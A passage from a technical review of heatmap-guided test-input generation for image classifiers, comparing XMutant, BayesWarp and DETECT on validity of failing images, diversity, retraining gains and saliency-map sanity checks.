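DeepJanus's images kept their labels far more often here than XMutant's did, even though both tools move control points. Even if every image on which the assessors disagreed had lost its label, about 89% of DeepJanus's images would have kept theirs. One likely reason is that DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digits on either side of the classifier's boundary, while XMutant accepts any digit that causes a failure. The step limit was also twice as large in the XMutant experiments. The size of the gap is uncertain because the studies used different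 classifiers and Riccio and Tonella's MNIST images all started from the digit 5.

A newer generator's raw failure rate can reveal little about how many of the failures are real. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compares three kinds of generative model, using 364 human assessors. One generator made the classifier fail on all 99 of its MNIST seeds, but both of an image's assessors agreed that it was valid in only 73 cases, and only 36 of those images kept their label. Another generator, fine-tuned on pictures of pizza, made the classifier fail on all 73 of its seeds, and 63 of the images were valid and kept their label.

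Larger changes can produce more real failures, even when a smaller share of the failures are real. In the same benchmark, a second MNIST generator produced 8 failures with small steps, 5 of them valid and label-preserving. With steps ten times as large, it produced 96 failures, of which 42 passed both checks.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for its generator, HyNeA. On ImageNet classes, HyNeA caused a failure every time, and people judged that 79% of the images they checked kept their original label. A rival generator also caused a failure every time, but only 46% of its images were judged to have kept their label. The human study was small, with two images per class for each method. The 20 raters often disagreed about whether a distorted image still showed its original object, which is partly a matter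 of opinion. Their agreement score was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

Checking every image by hand is slow, so *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic and human checks. The tool computes 13 measures of how a changed image compares with its original and trains a simple classifier to judge from them whether the changed image is valid. It passes uncertain cases to a person and retrains on the answers. Its average accuracy was 97%, well above that of two validators that each use a single measure. A fuzzer could filter its failures this way before reporting them, but the filter would need to learn from examples of images whose correct label has changed.

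### BayesWarp counts any changed answer

Chen and colleagues treat a failure as a wrong answer. In BayesWarp, Duan and colleagues count any change of answer as a failure, even if the new answer is correct, because they see the change as a sign that the classifier's decision is unstable.

They also acknowledge that on large collections, the oracle may detect confusions between closely related classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for tiger sharks and great white sharks, and mistaking one for the other is less serious than mistaking a shark for a pizza.

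No people checked BayesWarp's images. Duan and colleagues instead measured how similar each failing image is to its seed, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers e, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = e(seed) · e(failure) / (‖e(seed)‖ · ‖e(failure)‖)

The highest possible score is 1. The table shows how the failures were distributed, with the SmoothGrad version representing BayesWarp.

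| Similarity to the seed | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.8 or more) | 32% | 38% | 58% | 71% |
| Medium (0.6 to 0.8) | 42% | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| Low (below 0.6) | 26% | 26% | 18% | 7% |

BayesWarp's failures look closest to their seeds, but the averages don't cover the same images. NSGen wasn't run on MNIST, where BayesWarp scored high, so part of the 13-point gap between the two methods may come from the choice of datasets.

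The score also doesn't reliably show whether an image has kept its label. A 3 and an 8 are both white curves on a black background, and CLIP may give them a high similarity score. Duan and colleagues could have calibrated the score by computing it for pairs of real digits from different classes. If many such pairs scored above 0.8, a high score would not show that a 3 had remained a 3.

The second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares two whole sets of images. It passes both through a network trained on photographs and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

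FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that the two sets of images are more alike. BayesWarp had lower values than the competing fuzzers on all six networks. But a low FID doesn't show that the images kept their labels. If a fuzzer turned every 3 in a collection into a convincing 8 and every 8 into a convincing 3, the FID would still be close to 0. Weissl and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.82, between FID and how realistic people thought the images were, but they didn't test whether FID also correlates with label preservation.

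Restricting changes to the heatmap's region seems to keep BayesWarp's images closer to the originals. When Duan and colleagues let the search change the whole image, the FID roughly doubled or more on every network, and the typical similarity fell from about 0.92 to between 0.73 and 0.79. Some of this is unsurprising, since the restricted search leaves more pixels unchanged.

On MNIST, BayesWarp's brightness changes can't change the shape of a stroke. Its false failures are therefore more likely to be illegible images, with faded ink or a grey background, than well-formed digits of another class.

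### How many different weaknesses?

A thousand failures from one seed may all have the same cause. When BayesWarp continues from an image that has already failed, the next small step often produces another failure that looks almost identical. XMutant keeps only one failure per seed, but failures from different seeds can still share a cause.

Duan and colleagues measure diversity by counting the distinct wrong classes among the failures. BayesWarp reached 5 to 6 on MNIST and 8 to 9 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum for any one seed is 9. On ImageNet, the SmoothGrad version reached 799 on VGG19 and 763 on ResNet50.

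BayesWarp's schedule of target classes should raise this count, because it stops the search from using its whole budget on the easiest wrong class. But none of the experiments run BayesWarp without the schedule, so its contribution is unknown. A fuzzer that finds more failures also has more chances to reach a new class.

The ImageNet figures are hard to explain. Like the failure counts, they appear to be averages per seed, judging by their decimals. If so, the average photograph received about 800 of the 999 possible wrong labels, which would be a remarkable success rate with only about ten mutations per target. Duan and colleagues don't discuss it.

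Even an accurate count of wrong classes is only a rough guide to the number of weaknesses. If greying the background makes the classifier read a 3 as an 8, a 5 or a 9 depending on the brightness, the count is three, but low contrast may be the only weakness. A classifier might also read one 3 as an 8 because a gap has narrowed, and another 3 as an 8 because a stroke has faded. The count would then be one, although the two problems might need different training images to fix.

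Chen and colleagues instead checked how well the failures covered the range of real digits. They used a pretrained network to place real and generated digits in a space where similar images lie close together. Around each real digit they drew a neighbourhood extending to its fifth-nearest real digit, then measured the share of neighbourhoods that contained a generated digit. The share was 41% for XMutant, 34% for DLFuzz, 11% for DeepXplore and 5% for FGSM. DeepXplore's figure is too low for a fair comparison because it comes from only 44 images, compared with 500 for the others.

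This measure rewards variety without rewarding images that look nothing like digits, but a 3 that has become an 8 is still close to real digits and improves the score. The result shows that XMutant's failures are varied and digit-like, though some of that variety may come from images whose correct labels have changed.

### Does retraining on the failures help?

If the failures expose real weaknesses, training on them should improve the classifier. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 failures from each fuzzer, spread as evenly as possible over the seeds and wrong classes, and trained each network on them for 10 more epochs (passes through the data). BayesWarp's failures raised accuracy on ordinary test images more than the other fuzzers' failures did.

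They also compared BayesWarp with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong adversarial attacks, using 10,000 generated images from each method:

| Network | Images | Accuracy before | Change with BayesWarp | Change with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 98.12% | +0.44 points | −2.03 points |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 88.31% | +0.41 points | −2.27 points |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.52% | +0.74 points | −1.64 points |

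The gain removes nearly a quarter of the remaining errors on MNIST, but only 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AutoAttack's failures covered fewer wrong classes than BayesWarp's (3.2 versus 5.2 on MNIST).

The gains are modest evidence that most of BayesWarp's images kept their labels. Training usually uses the seeds' labels, and if it did here, turning a large share of the 3s into 8s would have taught the network to call an 8 a "3". But a network can improve despite some wrong labels, so the gains don't establish the validity rate.

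The drops in accuracy after training on AutoAttack's images don't show that its failures are false. Training on adversarial images often makes a network more resistant to attack but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and Duan and colleagues measured only the accuracy. The FID of AutoAttack's images was also very high, between 266 and 473, which suggests that the changes were unusually strong for an attack meant to alter images only slightly. A tighter limit on the changes might have made the drops smaller.

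Of the two sets of failures, BayesWarp's were clearly more useful to a tester who wants to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the heatmap or from finding real errors. Duan and colleagues argue that ordinary data augmentation is unlikely to explain the improvement, but they didn't test this by retraining the networks on the same seeds with random brightness changes. They also didn't rerun BayesWarp on the retrained networks to see whether the weaknesses had gone.

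## When does the heatmap mislead the fuzzer?

A heatmap-guided fuzzer wastes mutations if the heatmap marks areas that the classifier barely uses. The fuzzer can also miss weaknesses when the heatmap is accurate, because it seldom or never changes areas with low heatmap scores.

### Heatmaps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap of the same image at each stage. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a heatmap that reflects its learned behaviour should have changed a great deal.

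The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the layers, failed because its maps hardly changed at any stage. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. Neither XMutant nor BayesWarp uses these two methods. Grad-CAM's pass depends on how changes in the maps are measured. On photographs, its maps changed about as little as those of the failing methods when compared by local structure.

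Integrated Gradients, which both fuzzers use, had a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still recognisable in its map after several stages, and the order of the pixels by absolute heat stayed similar. But the signs of the heat values became random almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues replaced the top layers. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map.

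This effect is extreme on digits. Suppose 150 of a digit's 784 pixels contain ink. With a black baseline, the other 634 get a heat of exactly 0, whatever the network's weights. Even if the trained and untrained networks gave unrelated absolute values to the inked pixels, the rank correlation between the two maps would be about 0.99. A tester who runs this check on MNIST should compare the maps only on the inked pixels.

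In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but learns nothing about what distinguishes a 3 from other digits. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but its Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit.

Even an untrained convolutional network can produce a map that resembles an edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a single 3 by 3 filter network, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. That pattern is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge. XMutant's control points lie on or near the edges of strokes, so a heatmap could give them plausible weights and attractors even if it contained little information about the classifier.

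*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. When a picture contains a single object, the maps of trained and untrained networks can both highlight it. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. MNIST has one object per picture, so it's poorly suited to telling whether a method ignores the network or the maps look alike because there is only one object to highlight.

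### Newer tests and the disagreement between methods

Whether a heatmap passes a randomisation test can depend heavily on how the tester compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a small network for medical images and compared its built-in heatmap with the original. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the hottest tenths of the two maps fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is more relevant to BayesWarp, which keeps only the hottest 10% of pixels.

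*Playing the network backward* (2026) found something similar for LIME and Kernel SHAP. After two large networks were fully randomised, the maps still had a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the originals, because both methods take the outlines of their patches from the image. The patches' order of importance changed much more. A fuzzer that picks patches by heat uses this order, so the unchanged outlines do it little harm.

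*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) treats these results as part of a wider statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper lists methods for explaining neural networks that likewise produce plausible results on random networks, and recommends comparing every finding with the result from a randomised copy of the network. It also argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, so collecting more data won't necessarily single one out.

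That would allow different heatmap methods to disagree, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey say much of the disagreement is harmless. The plain gradient and Kernel SHAP measure different quantities, so there's little reason to expect their maps to match. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that the two methods explain the same output and score features of the same size.

A stable heatmap can also mislead the fuzzer. Duan and colleagues attribute BayesWarp's good results with SmoothGrad to the steadier regions SmoothGrad produces, but *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that a random map, drawn once and reused for every image, is perfectly stable and contains no information about the classifier.

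### Does a fuzzer need a faithful heatmap?

A supporter of heatmap guidance can reply that most of this criticism concerns explanations for people. A doctor needs a heatmap to show what the network relied on, whereas a fuzzer only needs it to help find useful mutations. The oracle checks every mutation, so a bad one wastes one run of the classifier.

The BayesWarp results give this reply some support. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test more clearly than Integrated Gradients, yet Duan and colleagues found more failures with Integrated Gradients on all six networks, from 4% more on VGG16 to 43% more on LeNet-5. The test therefore doesn't predict which method helps a fuzzer most. But the two methods also differ in resolution, which may affect BayesWarp more than faithfulness does.

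Méloux and colleagues warn that a benchmark of usefulness can itself produce false discoveries if it lacks a proper comparison. XMutant beats random mutation, but random mutation uses no heatmap. A stricter test would fuzz the trained classifier with heatmaps from untrained copies of it. Twenty copies would be enough, because the real heatmaps would have only a 1 in 21 chance of leading to more failures than every copy's heatmaps by luck, just under the usual 5% limit. If the untrained copies' heatmaps did equally well, an edge map or something else that ignores the classifier could probably replace the heatmap.

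A tester could also measure directly whether the heat predicts useful mutations. For the 3 with 13 control points, the tester would move one point at a time the same short distance towards its attractor and run the classifier on the 13 results. If the supporter's claim is right, clearly more than half of the moves should reduce the lead of "3" over the next class, since small moves in random directions would do so about half the time. The points with the largest weights should also produce the largest reductions. If neither held over a few hundred digits, the claim would be wrong for that heatmap method.

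*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cautions that the results of heatmap faithfulness tests depend on the size of the changed areas, what replaces them and which class's confidence the tester measures. A fuzzer has an advantage here because its mutation and oracle already determine these choices.

### Flat gradients on confident inputs

If the classifier's score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even at a stroke that the classifier depends on. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) reports that vanishing gradients still affect many heatmap methods. XMutant's rescaling hides this problem because the pixel with the largest raw value gets 1, even if that value is only 0.000001. Noise may then determine where the fuzzer mutates.

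A tester can detect this by recording the heatmap's largest raw value before rescaling and looking for seeds where it's unusually small. Another sign is a logit that stays the same through dozens of guided mutations. Switching to Integrated Gradients helps, and so do larger mutations, which can move the image off the flat part of the curve.

The heatmap should also explain the logit instead of the confidence. With two classes, the derivative of the confidence p is

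∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂(z₁ − z₂)/∂x

At a confidence p of 0.9999, the factor p(1 − p) makes the gradient about 10,000 times smaller. This factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling restores the pattern unless rounding has already destroyed it.

### Small cues on coarse maps

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) describes how coarse maps can miss small cues in generated pictures. Grad-CAM and related methods often highlighted the same central area regardless of which generator made the picture, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad better captured each generator's characteristic flaws. The coarse maps seemed effective on CIFAR-10, so low resolution may be less of a problem on small images.

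BayesWarp discards small patches after computing the heatmap, so it can miss a small feature even when the heatmap is precise. If an ImageNet classifier relies on a logo of 10 by 10 pixels, BayesWarp would drop the logo unless the hot patch extended far enough beyond it to reach the minimum of 250 pixels.

A tester can find such cases by computing a SmoothGrad map for each seed in a sample and counting how many of the map's hottest pixels lie outside the fuzzer's region. If many do, the tester can lower the minimum patch size, take the Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer, or give part of the budget to regions from SmoothGrad.

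The fuzzer could divide its budget among methods according to each one's record so far. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* does this with its five signals, none of them a heatmap. On handwritten formulas, weighting the signals by reliability gave a failure rate of 9.7%, up from 6.7% with fixed weights.

### Weaknesses in cold areas

A heatmap can show an area as cold even though the classifier would react strongly to a change there. Integrated Gradients does this with the gaps on the left of a 3. In a photograph, an empty patch of sky may have no influence on the answer until a bird appears in it. The heatmap describes the picture before the mutation, so it can't cover everything a mutation might add.

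BayesWarp does not change cold areas of the image unless they fall inside one of its boxes. Even XMutant cannot select a control point with no heat above the cut-off nearby until the heatmap changes. If either tool finds few failures, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust in the cold areas.

The simplest remedy is to make some of the mutations at random places. Suppose one random mutation in 200 would expose a weakness. If a tester reserved 10% of BayesWarp's 10,000 mutations for random places, the chance of finding the weakness on one seed would be 99%. With XMutant's limit of 1,000, the chance would be 39%, though the tester would very likely still find a weakness that several seeds share. The search would need about 11% more rounds to make the same number of guided mutations.

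The tester can also use these random mutations to check whether the heatmap helps, by recording whether each one fell in a hot or a cold area and how much it reduced the original class's lead. If mutations in cold areas reduce the lead about as much as those in hot areas, the heatmap isn't helping on that classifier. This can happen, as in XMutant's driving experiment, where moving the road towards the colder side sometimes worked better.

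### Heat on the background

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise boats mainly by the water around them. An accurate heatmap will highlight the water. If the fuzzer then changes the water and the classifier no longer labels the image "boat", the failure is real, because a person would still see a boat.

When a classifier relies on the background to recognize a boat, the heatmap assigns little heat to the boat, so the fuzzer hardly tests whether the classifier can handle an unusual hull or sail. The fuzzer may also report hundreds of failures with the same cause. A tester can check for this by outlining the object in a sample of seeds, by hand or with a segmentation tool, and measuring what share of the heat falls outside the outline. If the share is large, it makes sense to record the shortcut as one weakness and rerun the fuzzer with its mutations confined to the object.

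Measuring heat outside the outline won't reveal a shortcut on the object or right next to it. For example, a classifier that checks faces for glasses might rely on the eyebrows, which are so close to the glasses that both lie in the same hot area.

### Testing properties instead of places

A heatmap shows where a classifier is sensitive, but not whether it responds to the colour, texture or shape of what is there. BayesWarp makes areas brighter or darker, so if the classifier is sensitive to the shape of a pair of glasses, BayesWarp may apply the wrong kind of change to the right area for 10,000 rounds. Some properties, such as the exposure of a photograph, affect the whole image and have no specific location for a heatmap to highlight.

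DETECT, by Chen and colleagues, changes such properties one at a time. It uses StyleGAN, a generative model whose latent code contains 9,088 numbers called channels, each of which mostly affects one property. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate an image from a random code and run the classifier on it.
2. Score every channel by its effect on the logit, using the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, and keep the highest-scoring channels in each layer of the generator.
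3. Change each of these channels by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the logit. Keep the change if the logit drops by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, the original, the changed image and a map of the differences. It decides whether the change concerns the task, for example whether glasses have appeared or disappeared.
5. If the change is irrelevant to the task, report a spurious feature. If it is relevant, adjust the channel until the image lies close to the point where the classifier's answer changes, and let the vision-language model label the result.

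The derivative in step 2 passes through both the classifier and the generator. This is possible because StyleGAN is a neural network, unlike the drawing library in XMutant. DETECT also keeps the derivative's sign, which determines the direction in which to change each channel.

Chen and colleagues compared DETECT with Mimicry, which blends the latent codes of images from different classes and improves the blend by trial and error. The results in the table are for a simplified version of DETECT without step 4. A smaller distance means the generated image is closer to the classifier's decision boundary.

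| Task | Seconds: DETECT | Seconds: Mimicry | Distance: DETECT | Distance: Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 | 96.8 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 | 96.3 | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 | 51.0 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 | 12.3 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

DETECT was faster on every task and changed the images less, but Mimicry got closer to the decision boundary on cars. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car detector is robust enough to require broader changes than a single channel can make. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because the two tools also use different search methods and latent codes.

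DETECT's more distinctive result concerns ResNet50, a convolutional network, and SWAG ViT, a vision transformer, both of which recognise glasses almost perfectly. SWAG ViT cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another, instead of sliding filters across it as ResNet50 does.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Changed images with a large drop in the logit | 548 | 524 |
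| Different channels behind them | 236 | 450 |
| Images left after removing channels that mattered only once | 415 | 168 |
| Share of these in which the change concerned glasses | 79% | 33% |

ResNet50's irrelevant features included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG ViT responded to face width, lighting and exposure. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Chen and colleagues also ran SpRAy for comparison, which sorts heatmaps into groups of similar patterns. The heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, but SpRAy couldn't show whether the network was using the glasses themselves or something that tends to occur with them.

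The figures for SWAG ViT are less reliable than those for ResNet50, because they cover only 32% of its large drops, compared with 76% of ResNet50's. Chen and colleagues retrained all of ResNet50 on faces but only the final layers of SWAG ViT, and they suspect that this explains SWAG ViT's reliance on irrelevant features. The result therefore doesn't show that transformers in general rely more on such features.

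Retraining ResNet50's last layer with the generated images left its accuracy on real faces at 99.7% and raised its accuracy on generated images near the boundary from 93.5% to 100%. Those test images came from the same generator and labelling model as the new training images, so the improvement may not extend to other difficult images.

DETECT can only test properties that the generator can change separately, and someone has to train a suitable generator for each kind of image. A mistake by the vision-language model can also cause a real weakness to be labeled as an expected change, or the reverse.

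### Access and architecture

A tester of a commercial model often has no access to its weights, which rules out gradient heatmaps and leaves slower surrogate methods such as LIME. Chen and colleagues measured the cost of working without gradients in DETECT by changing each channel slightly and recording the logit:

| How DETECT scores the channels | Seconds | Average drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
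| Plain gradient | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| One small change per channel, without gradients | 139.5 | 0.06 |

The last method takes longer because it runs the classifier 9,088 times. The much smaller drop is odd, because a small change to each channel should give nearly the same scores as the gradient. Perhaps the changes were so small that rounding errors distorted the results. If so, larger changes might close most of the gap in quality, though not the gap in time.

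A tester who lacks the access needed to compute heatmaps on the classifier under test could compute them on another network trained for the same task, but this is risky because the two networks' heatmaps may differ. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of medical images in which heatmaps were hard to reproduce across network architectures.

All the image networks in the XMutant and BayesWarp experiments are convolutional. Duan and colleagues leave other kinds of network to future work. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on a vision transformer without modification. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the last convolutional layer, usually the values the network computes for each image patch.

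Most evidence on how well heatmaps work on transformers comes from randomisation tests. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), a heatmap method designed for transformers passed because its maps broke down as the weights became random. In *qZACH-ViT*, which also uses a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients changed more under randomisation than any other method. It did better there than on the convolutional networks of 2018, though the two tests used different images and measures.

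For text, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients, word masking and attention scores to choose which input words to mutate when testing transformer language models. DETECT is the closest equivalent for images, but it scores latent channels instead of pixels. On SWAG ViT, the large drops came from 450 different channels, nearly twice as many as on ResNet50, so a channel that worked on one image seldom worked on the next. If pixel heatmaps vary as much on transformers, a fuzzer would gain little from reusing one image's map on another and would have to compute a new one for every seed.
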